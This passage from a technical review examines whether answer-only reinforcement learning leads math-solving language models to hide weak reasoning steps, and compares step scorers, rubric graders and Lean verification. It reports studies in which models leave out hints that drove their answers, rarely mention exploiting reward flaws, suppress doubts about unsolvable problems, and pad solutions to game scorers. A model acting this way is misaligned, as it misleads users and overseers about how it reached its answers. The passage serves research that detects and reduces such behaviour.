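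To answer this question, researchers would need to train copies of one base model on the same mathematics problems, rewarding some for correct final answers alone and others only when the reasoning was also sound. They could reward further copies at random to separate the effect of the reward from that of additional training. Each version would need several training runs, because *Why2Speak* reports more variation between runs with the same reward than between different rewards. Experts who did not know which model had written each solution would then mark it, counting false statements and gaps separately. They would also need to mark the base model's solutions and compare the models on problems that all of them answered correctly. Otherwise, a trained model might look worse only because it had started to solve harder problems.

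Comparing different problems could show whether training discourages gaps in general or only those that lead to wrong answers. Trying a few small values gives the right number of solutions for x² − y² = 15. The equation x² − y² = 105 has four solutions, and a short search would probably miss the largest, x = 53 and y = 52. If final-answer training teaches a model to justify its steps, unproved claims that there are no more solutions should become rarer on both problems, but if it teaches only what the answer check can detect, they should become rarer on the second and persist on the first.

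Programs could mark simpler material. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated arithmetic word problems from diagrams that record which quantity depends on which. They converted each solution back into a diagram and counted it as correct only if every step and the answer matched. They report that rewarding correct steps improved the reasoning and reduced exploitation of the reward. Their models had only 100 million parameters. Every step in their problems is also a single arithmetic operation, so a program can tell exactly when one is missing, whereas finding a missing step in a proof often takes an expert's judgement.

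## Do models know which of their steps are weak?

A marker can find a gap by reading the solution, but whether the model concealed it depends on what information the model had when it wrote the solution. A model that writes "Clearly there are no others" may or may not have had information that the claim was unproved. Researchers have looked for this information inside models and in what models write elsewhere.

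### Reading errors from activations

As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to predict something from those numbers. Yuan and colleagues used a common kind, which computes

p(error) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each number in the list, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. Training adjusts the weights using examples whose outcomes the researchers already know. The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen wrong example as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

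Bangera and Gupta probed a model's activations for signs of particular wrong steps. They took grade-school problems that a 1-billion-parameter model had solved, planted an arithmetic mistake in an early step, such as a number that was 3 too large, and had the model write the rest. They then read the activations at a later number that depended on the planted one. From these, a probe could tell corrupted solutions from clean ones with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.84. The AUROC hardly changed across 13 checkpoints of final-answer training. But the training did not change the model much overall, since accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%. The first checkpoint also came after 200 training steps, so an earlier change in the signal would not show.

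A planted mistake is also easier to detect than a gap, because the text then contains a false statement. A probe like this might detect the false y = 2 in the solution to x² − y² = 15 that has the harmless slip. The solution that uses "clearly" in place of an argument contains no false number, and the experiment doesn't test whether a probe could detect the missing argument.

Yuan and colleagues' probe predicts whether a whole solution will end in a wrong answer. On new problems, its AUROC was 0.95 for a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.67 for the model's own stated confidence. On four other models, the probe scored between 0.72 and 0.85. For the 3-billion-parameter model, activations at the end of the first step were enough to reach 0.79, while a classifier that counted the words in that step reached 0.59. Yuan and colleagues treat this difference as a measure of concealment, but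 it doesn't show that a reader would have missed the problem. A classifier that counts words can't check mathematics, so it would miss a false equation that a student would catch.

A more basic doubt is that the early signal may reflect the problem's difficulty rather than a mistake in the solution. A model is likely to fail on a hard problem whatever it writes first, so a probe that responds to difficulty will do well without detecting any mistake. One of the paper's tests suggests that this accounts for a lot of the 0.95. The researchers generated 12 solutions to each problem and used the probe to select the least suspect one. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the selected solution was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 88% for a perfect one. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's selections were right slightly less often than random ones. A probe that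 could distinguish right from wrong solutions *to the same problem* 95% of the time would have come close to the perfect choice.

On 18 problems that the smaller model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, its wrong solutions had an average error score of 0.48, compared with 0.28 for its right ones. The same check showed no reliable difference for the one reasoning model, which had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, though only 14 problems were usable.

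### A signal the model may not use

Even a very accurate probe shows only that a researcher can extract the information. The researcher fits the probe's weights using the correct labels, and the model's later layers may not use the same pattern. To find out whether the model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Yuan and colleagues tried to correct errors by changing the model's activations in two ways. They removed the "error" direction as the model wrote, which changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points. They also blended activations from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. An equal blend made the smaller model's text incoherent, which cut its accuracy from 65% to zero. They conclude that the signal indicates errors but can't be used to correct them.

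This is reasonable for accuracy, since deleting the signal of an error doesn't supply the missing idea and so probably wouldn't fix the solution. But accuracy is the wrong outcome to measure when the question is whether models conceal weak steps. A more relevant test would be whether strengthening the signal makes the model express more doubt, for example by writing "I have not ruled out more" instead of "clearly". None of the intervention experiments measured that.

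Reasoning models often reach an answer partway through their working and then keep checking. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a probe to predict whether these intermediate answers were correct. Using its predictions to stop the model early cut token use by 24% without reducing accuracy. The researchers infer that the models encode whether they are right but fail to use this information. However, the probe assesses only the answers, not the steps that lead to them.

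A cruder test of whether models notice a bad step is whether they correct it. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) gave a 4-billion-parameter model solution openings that each contained one wrong step, such as an upside-down formula for the angles of a polygon, and let it continue. The untrained model reached the right answer on 20 of 100 problems. After ordinary final-answer training it solved 19, compared with 41% of problems without a planted error. A version trained on flawed openings with the same reward solved 24. The paper concludes that conventional training makes models more susceptible to errors, but 20 and 19 differ by only one problem, and even the difference between 19 and 24 is within sampling error. A safer reading is that the model usually failed to correct the wrong step both before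 and after training, so if it had information about the error, it mostly didn't act on it.

### Shortcuts that models recognise afterwards

Arcuschin and colleagues tested more directly whether models recognize their weak steps. They used 215 Putnam problems whose answers are hard to guess and kept only the solutions with correct answers. For each step that the written argument relied on, they used a judge model to assess whether the step made an obviously invalid deduction, whether that deduction made the answer easier to reach, and whether the solution acknowledged it anywhere. They then reviewed the flagged solutions by hand.

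| Model | Right answers | With a confirmed, unacknowledged shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 69 | 13 (18.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 114 | 5 (4.4%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 3 (3.7%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 172 | 2 (1.2%) |
| Qwen 72B | 41 | 10 (24.4%) |
| QwQ-32B Preview | 115 | 1 (0.9%) |

(The paper prints 8.7% and 2.4% for the last two models. Those figures fit the counts only if someone swapped the two totals.)

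The rates are far below the share of flawed solutions that Guo and colleagues found, because only blatant leaps that the model doesn't acknowledge count here. In each pair, the reasoning model has the lower rate, which is some evidence against the view that final-answer training encourages shortcuts. But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of training, because the Claude rows compare one model with its thinking switched on and off, and the other pairs differ in more than their rewards.

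In the separate conversations mentioned earlier, where models judged their own solutions, Claude with thinking off found a clearly illogical step in all 13 of its confirmed cases, but it also flagged 40 of its other 56 solutions. A judge that flagged 53 of the 69 solutions at random would catch all 13 about 2% of the time, so Claude's verdicts are somewhat informative. However, Claude objected to three quarters of its own right answers, so the verdicts don't show that it knew which steps were weak. The less capable models mostly missed their shortcuts, with Qwen 72B recognising 3 of 10.

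Arcuschin and colleagues also had Claude solve the 13 problems again, twice each. Of the 26 new solutions, 17 contained a shortcut, and only 5 of those reached the right answer, compared with 8 of the 9 without one. Claude seems to usually lack the argument on these problems and occasionally find it, rather than have it and withhold it. A final-answer reward would also have discouraged the shortcuts on these particular problems, since they mostly led to wrong answers, although 26 solutions is a very small sample.

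### Influences that models leave out

Researchers can more easily show that a model failed to mention a shortcut it used when they supply the shortcut themselves, as in the hint tests described earlier. They give the model a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer key, and count how often it mentions the hint when it switches to the hinted answer.

The best-known rates come from a 2025 study by Chen and others at Anthropic. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Final-answer training raised the rate modestly at first, but the rate then levelled off. When models learned during training to exploit a planted flaw in the reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Young ran similar tests on 12 open models, released up to early 2026,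 and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. This spread partly reflects real differences between models and partly the method of classification, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

These figures concern a model's reasoning as a whole. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* shows that information is often lost between the private working and the visible answer. Of the hint-driven cases, 55.4% mentioned the hint only in the working, 32.4% in both places, 11.8% in neither, and 0.5% only in the answer. Models varied widely. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its working but not its answer in 19.6% of cases, while GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned one in any of its 819 visible answers.

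This comes closer to concealment than anything in the probe studies, since the information was in the model's own text just before it answered. But the study counted keywords, and some of them, such as "source" and "pattern", can appear in thousands of tokens of working without referring to the hint. Visible answers are also much shorter than the working and leave out most of its content. Length can't fully explain the omissions, because models left out a professor's opinion in 38.7% of cases and an illicitly obtained answer in 62.7%. Embarrassment doesn't explain the pattern either, because the influence they left out most often was their own previous answer, at 72.2%.

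Researchers disagree about the role of training. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* suggests that final-answer rewards cause the divergence, but all 12 of its models had gone through reinforcement learning, so it had no comparison group. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more than ordinary models do, and proposes that rule-based rewards encourage this. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, gives a possible reason: scoring the explanation favours fluent, confident rationalisation, while scoring only the answer avoids that pressure. It adds that answer rewards can still make a model rely more on a spurious cue without making it more likely to mention the cue.

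A model can also fail to mention that its answer came from a hint and still have no weak steps in its derivation. Similarly, a solver who remembers that the answer is 2 might write a perfectly sound derivation to reach it.

### Answering questions that have no answer

If a problem lacks the information needed to solve it, every complete-looking solution must contain an unjustified step. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, made such problems by altering competition questions. One original question asks which number was erased from a list of consecutive positive integers starting with 1, given that the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The altered version omits the fact that the integers start with 1.

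A model trained on final answers assumed that there were 18 integers, correctly worked out that they would have to run from 27 to 44, and answered that the erased number was 37. But the question doesn't specify how many integers there are. If there were 35, running from 18 to 52, the erased number would be 21. The model's algebra was otherwise competent, and it gave no sign of doubting its assumption.

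Shi and colleagues told four small models to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer, and measured how often they gave that reply before and after training. On one set of unanswerable word problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 30% to 8%. The other models' rates also fell, and most ended near zero. This is unsurprising, because every training problem had an answer and a final-answer reward gives no credit for "I don't know".

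When the researchers replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusal on those, the same model refused 85% of the time. The two instruction-tuned models learned this within about 50 training steps, which suggests that they could already detect that something was missing but had not been rewarded for reporting it. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model barely improved until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training problems. Accuracy on ordinary problems mostly fell by 5 points or less, but it fell by up to 10 on one competition set. Refusals also rose to as high as 99% on factual questions with no answer. That figure is hard to interpret because the researchers did not include answerable factual questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%.

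*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) gives more direct evidence that models detect problems. When a question lacked a necessary premise, most of the reasoning models it examined raised the possibility very early in their working that the question might be unsolvable. They then repeatedly revisited the question, and abstained on only a small proportion of such questions. A model that writes down this doubt and then submits an answer without mentioning it meets the definition of concealment. The result can't show a motive for the omission, because the model may have dismissed the doubt before answering.

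Final-answer training also affects confidence on ordinary problems. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it on AIME 2024. Its average confidence in its answers rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy rose less, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.312 to 0.362. Ma and colleagues argue that this is built into the method, because the reward is greatest when the model puts all its probability on a single correct solution. But any mixture of correct solutions earns the same reward, so the reward allows this concentration without requiring it.

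These figures measure confidence in answers, not in individual steps. A model that was overconfident about its steps would be less likely to flag a doubtful line, but because it had too little doubt about the line, not because it was hiding doubt. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), rewarding right answers does not produce accurate confidence, so developers have to train for it.

### Compression, and text that doesn't show what mattered

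Much of what models leave out of their written reasoning needs no special explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise treating this reasoning as a window into the model, but accept that it need not record every internal computation. They say it must include the factors that mattered and describe correctly how they led to the answer. On this view, a solution worked backwards from a hint but presented as a derivation is actively misleading, while one that omits a memorised shortcut is "lossy, not false". They also cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate how often reasoning misleads.

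One of their examples is hard to place in these categories. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined ordinary addition with a kind of lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits, as taught in school. This account was false, not just shortened. But nothing suggests that the model could read its own lookup table, and if it couldn't, it had nothing to conceal.

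Readers can also have trouble telling which steps matter, even when the text is complete. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step mattered by restarting a model 50 times from each point in its solution and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry solution, two sentences beginning "Alternatively, maybe" introduced a search for a mistake. One made no difference, while the other led to a sign error in a point's position and raised the chance of reaching the eventual answer from about 52% to 94%.

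Du and colleagues also found that, with thinking on, 61% of a small model's solutions had a better than even chance of reaching the right answer from the first step onward, compared with 24% with thinking off. They describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. The test doesn't establish this, because each restart lets the model do the remaining work again. A high chance at the start may mean that the model already has the answer, or only that it can reliably do the calculation ahead.

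When other models read a solution, they could not reliably identify which steps mattered. Even a model trained for the task did poorly on solutions with right answers, though it came close to the best achievable score on solutions with wrong ones. A final-answer reward reinforces the solutions with right answers, and a step scorer can judge their steps only from the text.

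## Does scoring each step discourage gaps?

A step scorer, or process reward model, is a language model that gives each step of a solution a score, usually between 0 and 1. Unlike a final-answer reward, a reward based on these scores can penalize a bad step in a solution whose final answer is right. Whether it penalizes a gap depends on what the scorer has learned to predict.

### Two kinds of label

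To build a scorer, developers collect model-written solutions, split them into steps (often at line breaks) and label each step. They then train a language model to predict the labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the term "process reward model" covers both scorers that estimate whether a step is correct and scorers that estimate the chance that a solution that starts this way will end in the right answer.

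Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 human labels for the correctness of steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. A step passed only if it was correct, reasonable in context and free of calculations that were hard to verify. "Clearly there are no others" should fail as unreasonable, but the labellers could also see the right final answer, and someone who knew that the answer was 2 might have passed it. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses stricter criteria. A good step must fit logically with the steps before it, and a step that takes extensive effort to check counts as bad even if it is true, so the writer has to supply the justification.

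Human labels are expensive, so many developers infer a step's label from whether a model continuing from that step reaches the right answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had a model continue each solution eight times from each step, and counted the step as correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer. Requiring more continuations to succeed produced worse scorers.

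The earlier solver found two pairs of numbers and wrote, "Clearly there are no others." Nearly every continuation from that point will end with the answer 2, so the step gets the best possible label. The harmless slip, y = 2 instead of y = 1, gets the same label because the count is still two. Even if an unsound step leads to the right answer only a quarter of the time, at least one of eight continuations will reach it in 90% of cases.

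Conversely, a sound step in a difficult derivation can get a zero because the model continuing it isn't good enough to finish. According to *SCAN* (2025), a scorer trained on these labels estimates only how likely the completing model is to reach the right answer from that step. Like a final-answer reward, it can therefore give a gap a high score because the model can still reach the right answer.

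Zhang, Zheng and colleagues measured how often different scorers caught solutions that reached the correct answer despite a flawed step. They used examples from ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people have marked the first error.

| Source of the training labels | Labelled solutions | Flawed-but-correct solutions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations (a public dataset) | 440,000 | 3.8% |
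| Continuations (the researchers' own) | 860,000 | 22.2% |
| A large model's verdicts on the same 860,000 | 860,000 | 26.2% |
| People | 264,000 | 38.2% |

The human labels worked best despite being the fewest, but the scorer trained on them still missed more than 60% of the flawed solutions. A common test, in which each scorer picks the best of eight solutions, would not have shown the difference. The scorer trained on the researchers' own continuation labels picked a correct answer 65.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. A developer choosing between the two on this test would pick the one that caught fewer flaws.

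Zhang, Zheng and colleagues got better results by keeping only the solutions where the continuations and the large model agreed on the location of the error. Their 7-billion-parameter scorer then reached an overall F1 score of 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the scorer trained on human labels. F1 here combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions.

### The first comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first broad comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school word problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that stated something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. This definition does not cover a true claim made without an argument, so the labels did not target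 gaps.

In the best-known result, 12.4% of right answers from a model trained only on final answers contained a reasoning mistake, compared with 3.8% for the best method that used step labels. But the second model had also learned to imitate human-written solutions before any reinforcement learning. Uesato and colleagues trained other models that started with the same imitation training, and used a scorer to choose the final solution in each case.

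| Reinforcement learning after imitating human solutions | Right answers with a reasoning mistake |
|---|---|
| Reward for final answers | 3.7% |
| Reward from a scorer trained on final answers | 3.4% |
| Reward from a scorer trained on human step labels | 3.8% |

When training began from the same starting point, using human step labels as the reward gave no measurable advantage. The percentages are also rough, because the 3.8% could be from 0.5% to 7.1% depending on how the researchers handled disagreements between annotators. Surprisingly, the scorer trained on final answers matched the human step labels more closely than the answer labels it had learned from, which may explain why the step labels mattered so little. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their dataset, and on easy arithmetic a solution with a bad step usually gets the wrong answer.

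Lightman and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder problems. They generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems and used a scorer to pick one solution per problem. A scorer trained on step labels picked correctly 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers. Taking the most common answer was right 69.6% of the time.

The two scorers had learned from different solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison on a smaller scale with the same solutions for both, using their large step scorer in place of human labellers. Step labels again produced the better scorer. Labels for whole solutions also worked better when they came from the large scorer than from an answer check. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the large scorer's better handling of solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning.

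This is good evidence for using step scorers to choose between finished solutions. But the researchers did not use the scorer to train the model that wrote the solutions, and they judged each choice by its final answer. They also deliberately sent labellers persuasive solutions with wrong answers, so only about 14% of the labelled solutions ended in the right answer. The scorer was therefore trained on few solutions that reached the right answer through flawed steps. In one published example, it passed a step with a strange justification and flagged only the next step, where the factoring was false.

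### From choosing solutions to training on them

A scorer's flaws matter more in training than in selection, because training keeps shifting the model's solutions toward whatever scores well. DeepSeek avoided learned scorers in 2025 because models exploited them and retraining them took a lot of resources.

Ye and colleagues similarly explain that a scorer trained on a fixed set of solutions often misjudges the unfamiliar ones that a model writes on difficult problems. *VeriGate* also advises against relying on step scores as the main reward. The amount of sampling required is another obstacle. In *Step-GRPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which step-level methods needed more than 20 times as many sampled solutions as final-answer training.

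Even dividing a solution into steps is difficult, because models write in different styles. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that step scorers are often better than answer scorers at choosing among solutions. It is less clear that step scorers are better for reinforcement learning, where answer rewards sometimes work better.

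### When deleting a step raises the score

Many training methods need a single reward for the whole solution, so developers combine the step scores, usually by taking their minimum, product or average.

Suppose a solver of x² − y² = 15 writes four steps. The first two check that (4, 1) and (8, 7) work. The third argues that there can't be any more pairs because squares get further apart as numbers grow. This is the right idea, but it doesn't rule out any specific pair. The fourth concludes that the answer is 2. A scorer gives these steps 0.95, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.95.

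If we delete the third step, the remaining steps are all still true, so a scorer that responds only to visible errors gives them 0.95, 0.9 and 0.95. But the conclusion no longer follows from the steps before it. A scorer that judges whether each step follows from the earlier ones might give the conclusion 0.2.

| Solution and scorer | Minimum | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four steps | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
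| Weak step deleted, scorer detects visible errors | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Weak step deleted, scorer judges whether steps follow | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.68 |

Deleting the weak step raises the reward under all three rules with the first scorer, but lowers it with the second. What the scorer has learned to measure therefore matters more here than the rule for combining the scores.

The scorer has to notice the gap and also give it a low score. Under the minimum rule, deleting the weak argument still raises the solution's score if the unsupported conclusion scores more than 0.4, which is what the weak argument scored. The cutoff is 0.38 if the step scores are multiplied and 0.55 if they are averaged. If a scorer fills in missing arguments, as many of the physics instructors did, it will give the conclusion a high score and the incentive to delete will return.

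Step scores can affect a model's training even if the model gets no information about which step is weak. If some of its solutions include the weak argument and others leave it out, those that leave it out will get higher advantages. Over time, the model will write fewer weak arguments, whether or not it has learned to write better ones.

Li and colleagues compared models derived from the same 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, including L1-Exact, which other researchers had trained to keep to a requested length. On AIME 2024, L1-Exact wrote 2,855 tokens on average, compared with 11,815 for the original. Its average step score rose from 0.24 to 0.30, but its accuracy fell from 28.7% to 24.4%. Li and colleagues say that models of this type raised their scores mainly by discarding poor steps, not by making each step more effective. The result shows that step scores can improve while answers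 get worse, but it doesn't show a model learning to exploit a scorer, because the step scores weren't part of L1-Exact's training.

Li and colleagues' own reward gives extra weight to early and high-scoring steps, then divides the result by a factor that grows with the number of steps. If all steps score equally, a three-step solution earns about 9% more than a four-step one. Their best model reached 36.7% on AIME 2024 with 2,779 tokens per solution, so the method can both shorten solutions and improve accuracy. But favouring fewer steps also strengthens the incentive to leave out an argument. The main results cover accuracy, length and step scores, not gaps.

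### How adding up scores rewards padding

A fourth way to combine scores is to add them. The four-step solution then earns 3.2, and deleting the weak step lowers this to 2.8 even if the scorer misses the gap. But every extra step raises the total, even a useless one. For example, adding a line that repeats the original equation, with a score of 0.95, raises the total to 4.15.

Averaging has a milder version of this problem. Ten repeated lines with scores of 0.95 would raise the average from 0.80 to 0.91 without improving the weak argument. When Ye and colleagues added an average step score to the final-answer reward, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions. Average accuracy over five tests was 47.3% for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, compared with 49.9% for the final-answer reward alone. For a smaller model from a different family, it was 15.7% compared with 23.6%.

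Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, designed a reward that removes the benefit of padding. They call the method conditional reward modelling. For each step t, the scorer estimates h(t), the probability that the solution goes wrong at that step given that it has not gone wrong before. The reward for the step is

r(t) = log(1 − h(t))

Since h(t) is a probability, this reward is 0 for a step with no risk of error and negative for any other step, so extra steps can't raise the total. The rewards sum to the logarithm of the product of all the terms 1 − h(t). That product is the scorer's estimate of the chance that the whole solution reaches the right answer.

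In the researchers' experiments, two earlier kinds of step scorer produced the familiar failure. Rewards rose while accuracy fell and the text became almost entirely repetitive. Conditional reward modelling avoided this. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on AIME 2024.

| Training reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step scorer | 71.6% | 10.0% |
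| Final answers | 76.2% | 30.0% |
| Conditional reward | 77.8% | 43.3% |
| Conditional reward and final answers | 80.4% | 33.3% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 43.3% and 30.0% correspond to 13 and 9 correct answers. The conditional reward did about as well as checking answers and didn't need the reference answers while the model trained, though the researchers had used answer labels earlier to train the scorer.

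Gaps get through at that earlier stage. The method defines a wrong step as one after which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. When training the scorer, the researchers treated every solution with a right answer as free of wrong steps. A solution that ends "Clearly there are no others. The answer is 2" therefore trains the scorer to rate the jump as correct. Deleting a weak argument raises the total, as it does under the product rule, because the total is the logarithm of a product. The researchers also found that phrases such as "let's check" became more common during training, but counting phrases doesn't show whether the model checked anything.

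### Using step scores to select training examples

Ye and colleagues' method, PROF, uses step scores to select training solutions but not to calculate the reward. The model first writes more solutions than training will use, for example 16 instead of 8. An answer check divides them into right and wrong. A step scorer then ranks the right ones by their average step score, with a deduction for solutions that have only one step or too many, and PROF keeps the highest-ranked. From the wrong ones, it keeps either a random selection or those with the lowest step scores. It balances the numbers of right and wrong solutions as closely as possible, then trains the model with an ordinary final-answer reward.

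When step scores are used only to select solutions for training, a flawed solution with a right answer can lose its reinforcement, but it gets no penalty. In principle, adding high-scoring steps or deleting a weak one could still help a solution get selected, because the ranking uses the average step score. The incentive to do this is weaker than when step scores are part of the reward, because a higher score brings no extra reward once a solution is selected.

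The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.7% accuracy with PROF, slightly higher than the 49.9% it averaged with the final-answer reward alone. PROF still gave about 51% with a smaller, weaker step scorer, but adding that scorer's output to the reward gave 47.5%.

The effect on reasoning is less certain. In a test before training, discarding the half of the right answers with the lowest step scores removed 66% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%, so the scorer was only moderately good at finding them. After training, Claude found flaws in 6% of the PROF model's right answers, only slightly below the 8% for ordinary final-answer training. In the published examples, the model trained only on final answers tends to skip key steps, while the PROF model writes them out.

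Ye and colleagues also continued both models' solutions from each step and found that the PROF model's steps led to the right answer more often. However, "Clearly there are no others" passes the same test, so this result is weak evidence about gaps.

### When a program can check each calculation

On simple enough problems, a program can check the steps without a learned scorer. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems whose reference solutions include every calculation. The reward was the proportion of the model's steps that matched the expected calculations. Solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference lost some reward. The researchers compared this step reward with a final-answer reward and three mixtures of the two.

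| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Accuracy | Solutions with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% | not reported |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% | not reported |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% | 40% |

Rewarding steps alone gave 10 points more accuracy than rewarding answers alone. But it gave the lowest share of valid reasoning, although the paper's abstract describes its steps as more valid. The validity figures come from only 45 questions, so 22% and 40% are 10 and 18 solutions, and a difference that size could be due to chance. The mixture with 90% of the weight on steps did well on both measures, which makes it the most promising of the five.

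The two pure rewards seem to have produced different flaws. Palandye and colleagues describe the model trained on answers as jumping between points and sometimes omitting key transitions. The model trained on steps wrote out more arithmetic but repeated itself and introduced contradictions. Its solutions differed from the reference length by an average of 6.5 steps, versus 3.6 for the model trained on answers, so the length penalty did not prevent padding.

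Rewarding steps that match a reference solution is difficult to extend beyond simple problems. It requires a reference with every step written out, and a valid solution that takes another route may earn nothing for its steps. A solution can also match the reference's calculations without explaining why they were the right ones.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Requiring each line to name the lines it depends on can make deletions visible. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a four-line proof that if A is true, then B implies A. The last line cites lines 2 and 3. If someone deletes line 3, the last line cites a line that no longer exists, which a simple program can detect.

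Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, applies this idea to whole proofs. Every inference has to follow from the definitions and from results that Lean has already accepted. A writer can omit a step only if an automated procedure can fill it in, so "Clearly there are no others" would not pass. Lean does have a placeholder, "sorry", that lets a writer leave part of a proof unfinished, so a training reward has to reject any proof that uses it. Under that rule, a proof that leaves out a necessary argument fails and receives no reward.

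Developers already use Lean as a training reward. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, which solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, by reinforcing proofs that Lean accepted. Formal tools can also help with solutions in ordinary language. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes recent work by Kamoi and others that uses them instead of human annotators to train step scorers. But the resulting scorer is still learned, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* warns that learned step scorers bring back the risk of exploitation that answer checking had removed.

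Lean also checks a proof only against the statement someone has given it. Suppose a translator turns "How many pairs of positive whole numbers satisfy x² − y² = 15?" into the claim that at least two such pairs exist. Checking the pairs (4, 1) and (8, 7) is then a complete proof. The argument that there are no others is still missing, but Lean can't detect the gap because it is now in the translation. If the translator leaves out the word "positive", Lean will accept a proof that there are eight pairs, which is true of whole numbers in general but answers a different question. For AlphaProof's olympiad problems, people did the translation by hand. A system that trains on many problems needs to automate the translation and have some way to check the results.

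A complete proof can also be a poor explanation. Suppose x² − y² = 15, where x and y are positive integers. Then y is at most x − 1, so 15 is at least x² − (x − 1)², which is 2x − 1. Therefore x is at most 8, which leaves only 28 pairs to try. A Lean proof can establish the bound and leave the rest to an automated search. That proof has no gaps, but a student who reads it won't learn that x² − y² factors.

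## Do rubrics and partial credit for whole solutions work better?

For a rubric reward, a grader scores a whole solution against a written list of criteria. The list can include the arguments a solution needs, so a solution can lose points for leaving one out. A rubric can also give credit for part of an argument, whereas Lean accepts or rejects a whole proof.

### Writing a rubric for every problem

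Mang and colleagues designed their rubric reward to discourage the miracle steps they had catalogued. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a 10-point rubric for each training problem. They instructed the model to use criteria that a grader could observe, avoid vague terms such as "rigor" and "clear thinking", and allow any valid method to earn full marks.

The sample problem in the instructions is to prove that four given points form a square. A solver might get 1 point for stating what has to be shown, 6 for proving enough properties of the shape, and 3 for drawing the conclusion. Proving only that the four sides are equal can't earn all 6 points, because the shape could still be a rhombus that isn't a square. A similar rubric for x² − y² = 15 would reserve points for proving that there are only two pairs, and the solver who wrote "Clearly there are no others" would lose them.

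Gemini then scored many solutions against the rubrics, and the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict those scores. This grader reads the problem, the rubric and a solution, writes an analysis, and gives a score from 0 to 10. When people checked 1,320 of Gemini's scores, they thought 12 were too high and 7 too low.

Mang and colleagues compared the small rubric grader with two other ways of spotting right answers with flawed reasoning. The grader reached an F1 score of 0.693, while an existing 7-billion-parameter step scorer reached 0.381 and a small model given only a description of the six kinds of flaw reached 0.549. The rubric grader had an advantage in this comparison because it had learned from Gemini's scores and had a rubric for each problem. It did best when the researchers treated anything below full marks as flawed, but even then 17.6% of the solutions with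 full marks contained a flaw.

### What changed after training

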